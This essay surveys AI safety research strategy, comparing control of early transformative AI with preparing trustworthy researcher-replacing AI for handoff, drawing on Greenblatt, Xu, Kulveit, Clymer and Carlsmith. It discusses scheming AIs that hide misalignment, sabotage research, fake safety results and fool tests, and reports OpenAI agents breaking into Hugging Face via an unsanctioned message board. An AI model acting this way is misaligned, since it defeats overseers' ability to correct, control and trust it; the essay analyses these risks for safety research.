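# Dividing AI safety research between early transformative AI and AI that can replace researchers

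## The two stages of AI and the safety research each needs

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including harm from losing control of very capable systems. Researchers disagree about which future systems deserve most of their effort. Some concentrate on the first systems that will greatly speed up research, which people will still direct and check, while others concentrate on later systems that could do the research without people. According to one argument, if developers manage the first systems well, those systems can do most of the work of making the later ones safe. Researchers who accept this argument have good reason to put most of the available effort into the first stage, but those who reject it have to start on the second stage now.

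*Early transformative AI* means the first systems that greatly speed up research, and could cause serious harm if misaligned, but cannot yet replace the best human researchers. *Researcher-replacing AI* means AI that can do all the work of top human researchers, including judgement and strategy, so that developers no longer need people for it. *The Checklist*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, uses "early TAI" for systems that can automate large parts of research. A commenter on the essay uses "human-obsoleting" for AI that outcompetes top human experts. The commenter adds that such AI could rely on speed and breadth of knowledge, so it need not be much smarter than those experts, and preferably would not be. The second stage therefore begins well short of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

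### One research project at both stages

Suppose a developer trains a model by rewarding honest answers. The developer wants to know whether this method makes models honest or only teaches them which lies people catch. It will use the answer to decide how to train its next, more capable model.

| Part of the project | Early transformative AI | Researcher-replacing AI | How anyone could check the result |
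|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing this question over others | Suggests questions; people choose | Chooses | Only slowly, by whether the work pays off |
| Designing the experiment | Drafts a design; people correct it | Designs it | An experienced researcher reads the design |
| Writing the code and running the training | Does most of it | Does all of it | People test the code and repeat the run |
| Analysing the data | Does most of it | Does all of it | People redo the analysis |
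| Judging whether the finding will hold for the next model | Offers arguments; people weigh them | Reaches the verdict | By argument alone, until the next model exists |
| Deciding how to train the next model | People decide | Decides | By what happens afterwards |

Early transformative AI saves the most time on code and data analysis, where people can also most easily catch its mistakes. Mistakes are harder to catch in judging whether a finding will hold for later models. An experiment on today's model is evidence about a later one only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, and whether they are is a matter for argument. This is *conceptual research*, meaning research whose results no experiment can settle, so people must judge it by its reasoning. *Slop* is work that looks sound at first sight but is wrong or empty, without any intent to deceive. It does the most damage in conceptual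 research, where weak reasoning about the next model may read exactly like good reasoning.

*Automated alignment research* is alignment research in which AI systems do most of the work, with or without close human checking, so the term covers both kinds of AI in the table. A person who doubts a result from early transformative AI can still check the steps. With researcher-replacing AI, a human checker would usually be slower than the AI and no better at the subject, and at some point the developer is relying on the AI itself.

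### Misalignment, control and handoff

An AI is *misaligned* if it has aims or tendencies that its developers did not intend. Misalignment ranges from mild cases, such as flattering users, to seeking power. *Alignment* means both the opposite property and the work of producing it. Researchers worry most about *scheming*, in which an AI hides its misalignment so that it can gain power or protect its aims later. A scheming AI would behave well whenever it suspected a test, so developers could learn little from its good behaviour in tests.

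*Control* means measures intended to keep an AI from causing a catastrophe even if it is misaligned and tries to. Examples include monitoring the AI's work and restricting what it can reach. People who work on control assume the worst about an AI's motives and ask whether it could cause a catastrophe despite these measures. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen set out this reasoning in the alignment roadmap of the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). They consider control relatively easy to evaluate because evaluators have to estimate only what an AI can do and don't need to determine its motives.

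Research for the first stage therefore centers on control and evaluation. But the developer also wants good safety research from the AI, and Greenblatt and Larsen list several reasons why the developer might not get it. A scheming AI could sabotage the work or hold back. An AI that seeks approval could write what its reviewers like to read. An AI might lack the ability. Training also improves AI most on tasks with a clear score, which much safety work lacks. Only the first of these reasons involves an AI that means harm, so a developer could have excellent control and still get poor research.

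*Handoff*, which Greenblatt calls deference, is the point at which people let AI run safety research, build its successors and make strategic decisions. After handoff, people no longer catch bad decisions before they take effect, so the developer needs an AI with trustworthy motives, sound judgement and competence on work that nobody can check. The commenter on *The Checklist* likewise argues that ruling out gross misalignment is not enough, because the AI must also be philosophically competent and must really try on questions where nobody could tell if it had not. The commenter still expects gross misalignment to be the hardest part in practice. If that is right, the two stages share their largest research problem, and the extra demands of the second are real but smaller.

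### Three capability thresholds

*AI 2040: Plan A* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Much of its alignment roadmap deals with a less fortunate case, in which a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. This *lead time* is how long the company can spend on safety before a less careful rival catches up. Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft, and its numbers are their guesses. Still, the roadmap's three thresholds are the clearest available markers for the two stages.

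The first stage begins with *initial transformative AI*, which is AI that more than triples a developer's AI research and development (R&D) labour, as if every member of staff worked more than three times as fast. AI also qualifies if it can automate virtually all the work that a typical, reasonably senior research engineer at an AI company did in early 2025. Greenblatt and Larsen expect that at around this level, scheming will become a serious concern and AI will become very useful for safety work.

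The *minimum capability for handoff* is the level of general ability that would be enough for a handoff if the AI were also aligned and its developer had fixed any narrow weaknesses. Such an AI could at least automate AI R&D and continuing technical safety research. An AI can reach this level and still be untrustworthy, because the threshold covers only ability. Larsen's 80% interval for how much AI would be speeding up AI R&D by then is 5 to 100 times, and he says he is pretty uncertain even of that range. The range is wide partly because a safe handoff may require AI that is good at conceptual research. If it does, and AI stays comparatively bad at such research, AI development could become very fast long before any AI is able to take over safety research.

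The *maximum controllable capability* is the highest level of AI capability at which control measures still work. Above that level, either the AI can defeat the measures or they are too burdensome to justify the useful work they allow.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect the maximum controllable capability to be higher than the minimum capability needed for handoff, though they are unsure. If they are right, a developer can keep control of an AI that is already able to take over the research, and can use its lead time to find out whether to trust the AI. If they are wrong, AI will for a time be too capable to control but not yet capable enough to take over, and developers would have to get through that period with whatever alignment methods they already had. Greenblatt and Larsen also do not expect companies to treat the thresholds as firm lines. They guess that companies will keep scaling, and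 that a handoff will happen in practice as people become too slow to follow events.

### How the idea developed

In August 2022, OpenAI published a plan to train AI with human feedback, then train AI to help people evaluate other AI, and finally train AI to do alignment research. That same year, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a series of essays about a hypothetical company on the verge of transformative AI, with less careful rivals close behind. He considered using the company's first systems to align more capable successors, among other uses.

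In July 2023 OpenAI made the idea an official project. Its new Superalignment team set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which would then help align AI far more capable than people. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary on the announcement, accepts that moving in small steps would help with experiments but is "deeply skeptical". It argues that if each AI aligns the next, flaws are likely to be passed on as in a game of telephone, and the system doing the aligning is always weaker than the one it aligns.

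Later plans separate the two stages more clearly. *The Checklist* puts the alignment of early systems under its own heading, where the goal is to largely solve that problem by the time AI can automate large parts of research. Greenblatt and Larsen go further and treat an AI's readiness for handoff as a separate research topic, alongside control.

### Where AI systems stand now

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had created an automated research intern and hoped to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). As described, the intern is a first-stage system. It completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it works under human direction, with people setting the priorities.

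Newer figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) show how fast and how unevenly the agents are improving. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of tasks they completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run and serve models. Part of the rise could come from a change in the tasks, since staff choose what to delegate and may choose differently as the agents improve. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work they present as finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

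In September, Campbell (2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*) reported that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, according to the company's index of R&D automation. Anthropic had put the share below 1% in February. "Leads" still means work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the steepness of the rise deserves some caution.

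All these numbers are for labour, and progress does not necessarily speed up by the same factor. Suppose that coding takes half of a project's time, and the other half is spent waiting for computers and deciding what to do next. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of its former time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Safety research may gain less than AI development, because much of it is hard to check. One estimate in the *AI 2040* roadmap puts the speed-up of safety labour at the speed-up of AI R&D raised to the power 0.6. On that formula, a threefold speed-up of AI R&D speeds up safety labour about 1.9 times, and a fifteenfold speed-up does so about 5 times.

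OpenAI's data show a gap of this kind. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the amount of agent work per researcher rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days each day. Yet on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the index, puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. The two versions cover different periods and may not match exactly, but neither shows anything like an elevenfold change.

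The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR, an outside nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes how Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though that estimate is also very uncertain. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, some employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast.

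METR's figure also has weaknesses. The index behind it uses tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the models' abilities, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can verify less than usual.

Even so, the result suggests that the first threshold is close. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. If we assume, for illustration, that progress grows with the square root of labour, then labour must have become about three times as productive, which is where Greenblatt and Larsen put initial transformative AI. Their alternative test, automating virtually all of a research engineer's job, looks further off because agents fail at most tasks of four to eight hours. Agents have already shown that they can do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's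 agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation.

AI that can replace researchers is clearly not here yet. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, although the pace could increase further by default. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the OpenAI researchers who worked on safety and the later phases of training credited people with all the main ideas behind the company's latest models. Some of those who worked on the first phase had developed solutions jointly with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another still believed they were better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

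## The case for putting early systems first

The case for working on early systems first depends on which danger comes first and who will be best placed to deal with the next one. It doesn't require believing that later systems are less dangerous.

### The argument step by step

Early transformative AI will be the first AI that could do great harm, because the abilities that make an AI useful for research also make it dangerous. An AI that runs experiments for a company needs access to the company's code and computers, and a misaligned one could misuse both. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that systems good enough to automate alignment research may already be capable of catastrophic harm or of escaping human control. Buck Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, the nonprofit that has done much of the research on AI control. He pictures perhaps 100,000 copies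 of an AI inside one company, each working about 15 times as fast as a person, with permissions the company would be very careful about giving to a human.

The same AIs could do much of the remaining safety work. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, gives the reasoning in Habryka and Greenblatt's *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* (2024), a written dialogue. People may already be able to do useful work on AI that is too capable to control, but researchers with AI help could do any of that work later if they are far more capable in total. As an invented example, if early AI made each of 300 researchers ten times as productive, they would produce 3,000 researcher-years of work in a year instead of 300.

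Today's researchers should therefore concentrate on making early systems safe enough to use and productive enough to be worth using. They should leave most of the work on stronger systems to the researchers and AIs of that period. Greenblatt allows some exceptions. He wants a few research bets in case control fails for even the weakest AIs that would be very useful. He also wants developers to plan what their AIs will do and to start on each of those activities in advance. His partner in the dialogue, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had attacked the attitude that developers can build powerful AI and work out afterwards what to do with it. Greenblatt agreed that having no plan would be embarrassing. People disagree about whether today's researchers can usefully compete with those future researchers.

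Greenblatt suggests several uses for early AI. It could help make its own generation trustworthy enough for a handoff, or develop ways to control or align the next generation. A company working with governments could use its advantage to keep anyone from building stronger AI for a long time. Early AI might also help scientists emulate human minds on computers or make people more intelligent, though he expects both to be hard to speed up. The objection that AI will produce slop on alignment questions is a strong one against the first two uses, but much weaker against delaying stronger AI.

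The argument is also weakest when time is short. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt said the safety community had focused too much on optimistic worlds, and that a lot of the risk lies in desperate, rushed ones. A company with a month of lead time still has to avoid a catastrophe with its early systems, so the first step of the argument holds. But it may not have time to get much research out of them, in which case the second step fails.

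### Why control has such a large place

Making early systems safe could mean aligning them, controlling them or both. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024) treats alignment and control as two lines of defence, so a scheming AI causes a catastrophe only if both fail. If each failed independently one time in five, both would fail one time in 25. In practice, both would probably fail more often than that, since a company that is careless about one is likely to be careless about the other.

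Redwood thinks companies can control early systems without fundamental breakthroughs. Evaluating control doesn't require knowing an AI's motives, so Redwood considers control much more tractable than alignment as a way to reduce the risk from scheming over the following eight years, and worth investing in "to an extent at least similar to alignment".

Redwood also acknowledges the limits of control. If an evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from a scheming AI below 1%, Redwood would put the real figure at more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation may have missed something. And it expects control to fail for sufficiently powerful AI, so a company will need another approach after the early stage.

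### How much effort it deserves

In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* (2024), Mark Xu says that people should move between alignment and control until one more unit of research in either field lowers the probability of doom by the same amount. As long as an extra researcher does more good in control than in alignment, someone should switch to control. Each switch narrows the difference if people take the best projects first. Xu spends most of his own time on the alignment agenda of a research group called ARC, so he was not recruiting for his own field.

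Xu guesses that the right balance between alignment and control is near 50/50 among readers of his post. He tells readers who work on alignment that switching to control has about a 45% chance of being better by their own values. He doesn't explain how the two figures relate, but they would be consistent if one reader in eleven already worked on control, since moving 45% of the other ten would leave 5.5 on each side.

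Xu's main reason is that control is neglected and tractable. Security professionals already know a lot about employees who steal data or leak secrets, and researchers can build on that without first settling what deception is or how likely it is. He compares AI developers to a hedge fund that interviews its staff carefully but lets them take its trading strategies home on a USB stick, which rival funds would consider very foolish.

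Xu expects that control research might be easier for AI to automate than alignment research. This counts against his own position, because if researchers should leave to AI whatever it will do well, they have a reason to do less control research now. The best answer comes from a commenter on *I think alignment work is more promising than control work*, which favours a very different split. The commenter argues that developers can run control experiments on the actual systems once those exist, so much of the work today should be preparation for running them quickly.

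John Wentworth, who works on the theoretical side of alignment, objected that Xu had called control tractable and neglected without calling it important. Wentworth thinks work that does not address a bottleneck is close to useless, however well it goes. Xu answered that he is very unsure where the bottlenecks are, and that more work on control would help find them.

Xu's rule withstands this objection because it already takes importance into account. Research on an unimportant problem hardly lowers the risk, so the rule would assign nobody to it. But his 50/50 split depends on how steeply the risk falls with more work in each field, which nobody has measured. Another commenter pointed out that the even split is most plausible if "control" covers a broad range of work, while the arguments from tractability apply best to a narrow part of it.

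Redwood Research imagines an AI company with two teams, one much more competent than the other. One team has to minimise the probability that the company's next AIs are scheming, and the other has to ensure control. Redwood would assign control to the more competent team, because it thinks the quality of control work has more influence on the risk from powerful AI over the eight years from 2024.

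Greenblatt later narrowed the claim in the comments on *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*. He and his colleagues had in mind a company that, at some point before 2032, expects dangerously powerful AI within a year. He wrote that research before then is different, though he would still favour assigning the better team to control when the research has a specific application in view. A critic in the same discussion accepted the two-team distinction for a company's practical plans but not for research, since most research helps with both. The comparison is therefore good advice about staffing just before a dangerous deployment, but weak evidence about what researchers should do years ahead. Companies may face that staffing decision soon, since the first capability threshold appears to be close.

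A more basic objection is that this work matters little however a company staffs it, because most of the risk comes from stronger AI or from slop. Shlegeris replies that stopping scheming early AIs from succeeding at extreme subversion, such as escaping or massively sabotaging research, is robustly good. He finds the objection very unconvincing as a reason to give control less than, say, 20% of all safety research. He thinks sceptics should have to show that a scheming early AI would not be a problem. He admits he has never justified a number in detail, partly because that would take a detailed forecast of how powerful AI will develop.

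This is a good answer to anyone who would drop the work altogether. It doesn't show that the work deserves 20%, since robustly good work could still deserve only 5%. The answer also depends on which failures one considers serious. In *Buck's Shortform*, Shlegeris limits his interest to scheming by AIs that are just powerful enough to be extremely useful and dangerous, built by developers who make a reasonable effort to prevent catastrophe. Under those conditions, he does not consider failures without scheming a serious threat. Someone who thinks slop will cause most of the damage even at this stage will therefore reject the 20%.

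*I think alignment work is more promising than control work* reaches a much lower figure, recommending about eight people on alignment for each one on control, though it accepts that early AI should help with later alignment. Its author argues that control research pays off mainly within a certain range of capability, where an AI could take over if the research had not been done but could not if it had. The author expects this range to be narrow, because any AI able to take over the world is already a formidable opponent and will become a better one. Alignment researchers contend with training methods and data, which do not work against them in the same way.

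One commenter would settle for a ratio of 3:1 or 4:1, and also argues that AI companies already have commercial reasons to work on near-term alignment, so outsiders contribute less by working on it. Another replies that control becomes useful well before AI could take over, because weaker AIs could still sabotage the research meant to align their successors. That seems right, and it considerably weakens the case for 8:1.

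| Proposal | Share for control | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Xu | About 50% | Readers of his post working on alignment or control |
| Shlegeris | At least about 20% | All AI safety research |
| *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* | About 11% (8:1) | Alignment and control together |
| A commenter on that essay | 20–25% (3:1 or 4:1) | Alignment and control together |

These figures have different bases, so a smaller percentage doesn't always mean fewer researchers. The essay roughly estimates that 5–6% of technical safety researchers work on control and 20–25% on alignment. By that estimate, Shlegeris's 20% would more than triple control's share and give it nearly as many people as alignment has now, which is close to Xu's even split.

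### Faster AI and false comfort

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, replied to Xu that better control makes AI more economically useful, which would speed up the race between developers and make a pause harder to arrange.

Greenblatt doubts that the control research he favours has much commercial value. He gives bringing powerful AI forward by six months, when it would otherwise be five years away, as an example of an effect large enough to worry about, but he finds it very hard to believe that control research would do this. He thinks that if everyone who might do control research worked on AI capabilities instead, they might speed up progress by 5%, or about three months in five years, and that control research should speed it up far less. He does grant that better control would lead to more deployment if AIs were such obvious schemers that nobody could otherwise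 get useful work out of them.

This reply holds for work that only prevents harm. Stopping an AI from escaping does little to help anyone build a stronger one. The reply is less convincing for the other half of the programme, making early AI productive, because methods that get good work out of an AI will also help capability researchers. They may even help capability researchers more than safety researchers, since AI development is easier to check than much of safety research. Habryka raised this in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, and Greenblatt conceded that research which simply makes AIs more useful is worth less for this reason. Shlegeris has answered that the same complaint applies to anything that gives developers more options at this stage, which is true but does not refute the complaint. Researchers who accept the case for early systems should favour productivity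 work that helps safety research in particular, and can leave general tools to the companies that will build them anyway.

Wei Dai also fears that developers will use control as an excuse for further scaling. They would use controlled AIs to control more powerful ones, and the arrangement would become more fragile each time. Greenblatt replied that this requires a "weird intermediate level of competence", in which a company takes scheming seriously while control works but then fails to notice that it will stop working. He accepts that companies may use control as an excuse, but thinks they would find another excuse without it. He would spend more of the effort on evaluation than on new safeguards, so that outsiders can see when control is failing and say so.

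The first part of that reply is less convincing now. In the *AI 2040* roadmap, Greenblatt himself guesses that companies will keep scaling past the thresholds he would like them to respect, and a company with a close rival could do that without being confused. But the same guess supports the second part. If companies will scale with or without control, then control removes some of the danger and adds little.

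He also disagrees about the pause. Stopping at the brink would be harder in some ways, with more competitors close behind and more money at stake. But he thinks the case for a pause might be radically easier to make then than today, and that the time would be more useful because researchers could study very powerful AIs directly. This assumes that people outside the companies will have seen convincing evidence of danger by then.

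### Lost warnings

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks that control could suppress that evidence. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), he argues that control has little effect if alignment is going well. If alignment is failing, control may make moderately large accidents rarer without reducing the chance of a full takeover, and may even increase it. Societies already have many ways to resist a takeover, he says, so even without control they would usually stop the AIs that control stops. The public would be frightened, and society would perhaps act in response. If a company caught the AI internally, it might only issue a bland statement that its safety systems had worked.

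He compares control to a dam that holds back the yearly, five-year and ten-year floods, but not the fifty-year flood. People feel safe and build houses by the river, so the fifty-year flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

Greenblatt mainly argues that most of a scheming AI's dangerous behaviour would never become a public accident. If an AI sabotages safety research or quietly gains influence inside a company, either the company catches it or nobody does, and control makes catching it more likely. Leaving an AI uncontrolled to get a public warning would be worth the risk only if the AI were capable enough to escape and do obvious damage, yet so weak that it had almost no chance of gaining lasting power. Greenblatt thinks this combination is unlikely, because a capable schemer would wait until its chances were good. He also points out that nobody can know in advance whether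 an uncontrolled AI will cause a useful scare or a takeover.

Kulveit expects AIs to be clumsier. He thinks seeking power secretly is much harder than seeking it openly, so even quite smart AIs may make mistakes, and he would rather society learned from the mistakes of less capable systems. He also doubts that a company would shut down an AI it had caught. Redwood Research counts catching an AI in the act as a success largely because it expects this to make a shutdown far more likely, so the disagreement affects how valuable control is even if control hides nothing.

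The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 bears on both positions. According to Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, two METR staff members and Greenblatt, as Redwood's chief scientist, investigated how OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt had written that he did not expect public accidents until it was too late. But the AIs behind this one were nowhere near able to take over, so Kulveit was right that clumsy and visible failures would come first. The attack also happened more than two years after Redwood began publishing on control, which suggests that control research has not yet done much to hide such warnings. Part of what the public knows about the agents' actions comes from outside investigators, including a leading control researcher.

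Greenblatt's reply therefore holds for AIs that plan well, since letting them act would rarely produce a useful warning. Kulveit's concern is valid for clumsier AIs, but the problem comes mostly from what companies choose to publish. If governments required companies to report in detail what they catch, people would get much of the warning without the accident.

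## The case for preparing AI that can take over safety research

Because control will not hold against sufficiently powerful AI, some researchers plan to hand safety research over to AI. They would first make AI that can replace researchers and that people can trust, then leave the alignment of superintelligence to it, because they expect it to do that work better than people could.

### Why aim at a replacement

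Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, describes his goal as putting himself out of a job. He is working towards *human researcher obsolescence*, in which developers have safely replaced human researchers with AI agents. The world might still be in danger after that, but human technical researchers would already have dealt with most of the risks they could have reduced.

Clymer thinks the most extreme risks come from superintelligence, and his ultimate goal is still to make it safe. But people can evaluate a weaker AI more easily, so they can also train it more reliably to behave as they intend. He concludes that developers have a better chance if they first make a roughly human-level AI trustworthy and then have it do the remaining safety research.

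Even someone who accepts this might want people to prepare methods for superintelligence in advance, because the AI that takes over the research might have only a few months to finish it. Clymer replies that AIs working ten times as fast as people could do about five years of research in six months. They could also study the systems they had to align, which nobody can do today. He would still have some people work on methods for superintelligence, in case AI progress leaves even less time.

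The estimate of five years is too high if much of the research consists of waiting for experiments. If waiting takes up half the research time and AI doesn't shorten it, six months yields only about eleven months of research. Access to the right systems is the better reason to leave the work until later, because it doesn't depend on how fast AI can do research.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recommends a similar target. He borrows the idea of an *alignment MVP* (minimum viable product) from Jan Leike, who proposed it in 2022 while leading alignment research at OpenAI. Carlsmith uses the term for AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

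Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could align superintelligence on their own, they could also build an alignment MVP and have its help. They might also manage to build an alignment MVP even if they couldn't align superintelligence directly. He adds that everyone expects developers to automate capability research before they build superintelligence, so it is natural to consider the same path for alignment.

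This is a good argument about which approach is more likely to be feasible, but that approach could still be insufficient. Carlsmith accepts that even unlimited expert-level research might not be enough to align superintelligence. Developers would then have to refrain from building it, or turn to enhanced human researchers, such as human brains emulated on computers. A company might also build an alignment MVP and then give it too little time, computing power or staff.

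An alignment MVP doesn't require a handoff. People could let it do research and step in only when they saw a problem, and their supervision could help make it safe. Clymer's target is more demanding because human supervision no longer has much effect on safety by that point.

### Clymer's three forms of handoff

Clymer describes three jobs that a developer might entrust to AI. In a *one-time handoff*, the AI does all the remaining work needed to create safe superintelligence. In an *iterated handoff*, it only has to build a more capable successor that people can trust as much, and the successor then takes over. In an *advisory handoff*, the developer asks the AI whether it is ready for either of those jobs, and the AI may run experiments before it answers.

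Clymer would combine them. An AI advisor might be honest and forecast well, but its developer would not know what it should have considered. So he wants people to understand what the job involves before they accept an AI's claim that it can do it.

He illustrates the iterated form with an AI that reliably does what a particular expert would do in three months. It creates and tests an AI that can do six months of that expert's work, which then creates and tests one that can do twelve months, and so on. Seven doublings would turn three months into 32 years. At each step, the AI has to judge a system only somewhat more capable than itself.

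Small errors could still add up over many steps. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. The AIs would find and repair small errors, as the ball rolls back after a small nudge, but a large error would knock the ball out. He says he doesn't know whether real AIs behave like this. One critic replied that ten AIs working for three months each cannot generally do what one could do in six, because some reasoning has to happen in sequence and the AIs would lose information each time they passed work on. Clymer conceded that the scheme is probably far from the best one and expects real successors to come from other training methods. He wanted to illustrate that trust could survive many small steps if the first AI is not seriously misaligned.

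Clymer judges any handoff by whether it would be safer than continued human oversight. The AIs must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the job involves, and more trustworthy, which requires them to be about as safe as they appeared in testing. He expects trustworthiness to be harder to verify than capability.

A company can meet a requirement for human oversight even when its researchers can't check the AI's work. Clymer imagines AI agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, which is 5,000 eight-hour working days. A researcher might still have to press a button to approve a deployment but would not know if the agents were faking safety results, so the company would already have made a handoff without deciding to.

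Comparing an AI with a few overwhelmed human overseers makes handoff easier to justify but less reassuring, because the AI can be safer than they are and still be quite unsafe. Clymer says he does not try to assess the absolute level of risk. Replacing people with many copies of one AI could also remove useful variety. A persuasive but bad idea might spread through every copy, whereas a human overseer might have noticed and stopped it. Clymer's argument therefore assumes that the AIs do not all go wrong in the same circumstances.

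### Why control runs out, and when to hand off

Greenblatt describes handoff in much more detail in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). One reason to hand off to AI, besides the eventual failure of control, is that companies will find it harder and harder to compete if they keep people in charge of every decision.

Control can keep an AI from doing damage, but after a handoff the company also needs the AI to find a good overall strategy for handling AI risk, and people could hardly check whether it had. Greenblatt therefore doubts that an approach based mostly on control could support a full handoff, unless aligned AIs of roughly human ability were running the control measures.

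A company doesn't have to hand everything over to AI at once. If its AI is trustworthy at research but poor at strategy, people can keep making the strategic choices until a later AI is better at strategy. Greenblatt thinks deferring to AI on some tasks will be important well before a full handoff.

Greenblatt would make the full handoff when AI is only slightly more capable than the handoff requires. He expects more capable AI to be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee on any given task. A weaker AI is easier to control in the months before handoff, and it does less damage if it is stolen or turns out to be scheming. He also worries that companies may keep putting off the handoff while they continue to scale, because a handoff sounds more frightening than training a more powerful AI.

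Waiting for a smarter AI because it would work faster may save a company little time. Greenblatt compares AIs that work 20 and 500 times as fast as people. Suppose that people need three months to prepare a safe handoff, and that the AI then has to do work that would take people another 20 months. At 20 times human speed, the AI needs one month, for a total of four months. At 500 times, it needs little more than a day, for a total of just over three months. The company would save less than a month and take on extra risk. If a smarter AI is necessary, the AIs already in charge can decide to build it.

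The advice would be much harder to follow if an AI with the minimum capability needed for handoff were already far beyond people in other ways. Handoff might require AI that learns from as little experience as the best human experts do. Such an AI could train on far more experience than anyone gets in a lifetime, so it might quickly become vastly superhuman. Greenblatt guesses that handoff does not require this kind of learning, but he isn't confident, and he says the possibility makes handoff substantially less attractive compared with other options.

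### What the AI would have to be like

Greenblatt's target is an AI as capable as top human experts at safety research and at making the overall situation go well. Besides engineering skill, the AI would need to anticipate safety problems, think of important considerations, make good decisions with little feedback and do competent philosophy. He wants developers to speed up these abilities relative to more dangerous ones, so that a handoff becomes possible while AI is still comparatively weak.

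Top human experts disagree strongly about AI risk, but Greenblatt mostly rejects the objection that this makes expert-level judgement inadequate. He gives Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares as examples, and thinks judgement comparable to any one of theirs would probably be all right. Mistakes on difficult questions might make the work several times slower, perhaps five times, but he doesn't think they would greatly increase the risk if the AIs had a moderate amount of time. A company with a close rival may not have that time, since a fivefold slowdown turns one month of work into five.

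Greenblatt suggests that the AIs could also combine several experts' ways of reasoning. A commenter objected that experts don't do this themselves. Each acts on their own judgement, for example by helping AI companies or trying to hinder them, so AIs modelled on experts might have the same bias. Greenblatt said he had allowed for such biases, but granted that companies might prefer their own way of reasoning to a mixture.

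The AI's motives must meet a high standard too. It must not seek power for its own ends, and it must be *corrigible*, meaning it is honest with the people in charge and lets them correct it or shut it down. It must also make a real effort on vague, open-ended work that nobody can check. As a rough baseline, Greenblatt asks that handing the work to the AI be as acceptable as having a diverse group of relatively virtuous safety researchers do it. People would still make the long-run decisions about values, such as how they want Earth to be governed.

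The AIs would have to stay this way throughout an enormous project. Greenblatt pictures thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed for months. Four months at that speed is almost 17 years of work per copy. The copies would mostly talk to one another, and they could develop shared delusions or echo chambers that no human researcher would have the background to recognise.

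### Testing an AI before handoff

Greenblatt would rely largely on *behavioural tests*, which judge an AI by what it does, to find out whether it meets these standards. Some would measure whether it can make progress in a field where people are better able to judge the results, such as string theory. He suggests keeping known results out of its training data. Other tests would try the AI on real safety work, briefly examine how it makes decisions, or check whether it misbehaves when it has an easy opportunity.

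These tests are informative only if the company has ruled out scheming in some other way. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its AI is a schemer. If a capable schemer is as likely to pass the tests as a trustworthy AI, the chance is still one in five after a perfect result. Greenblatt therefore assumes for most of his account that developers have separately solved this problem and others that could make the test results misleading, such as people tampering with the training data.

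This is a very large assumption, and critics of Clymer's plan have focused on it. One argued that if a company detects scheming and trains the AI to stop, the company will usually be unable to tell whether it has removed the scheming or only the sign of it. The critic considered this uncertainty nearly the whole alignment problem. Clymer agrees that preventing such deception is the main problem people have to solve. He thinks they can study when it arises and look for training methods that avoid it, checking their progress with independent detection methods. The critic accepted that some progress of this kind is possible, but only if researchers constantly suspect that they are fooling themselves.

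Greenblatt expects testing to be hard even without scheming. A company could test the AI for a fifth of the time it would have after handoff. In one month at 50 times human speed, the AI could finish a project that would take people more than four years. But when checking such a project is no easier than doing it, people would need many months or years to judge the result.

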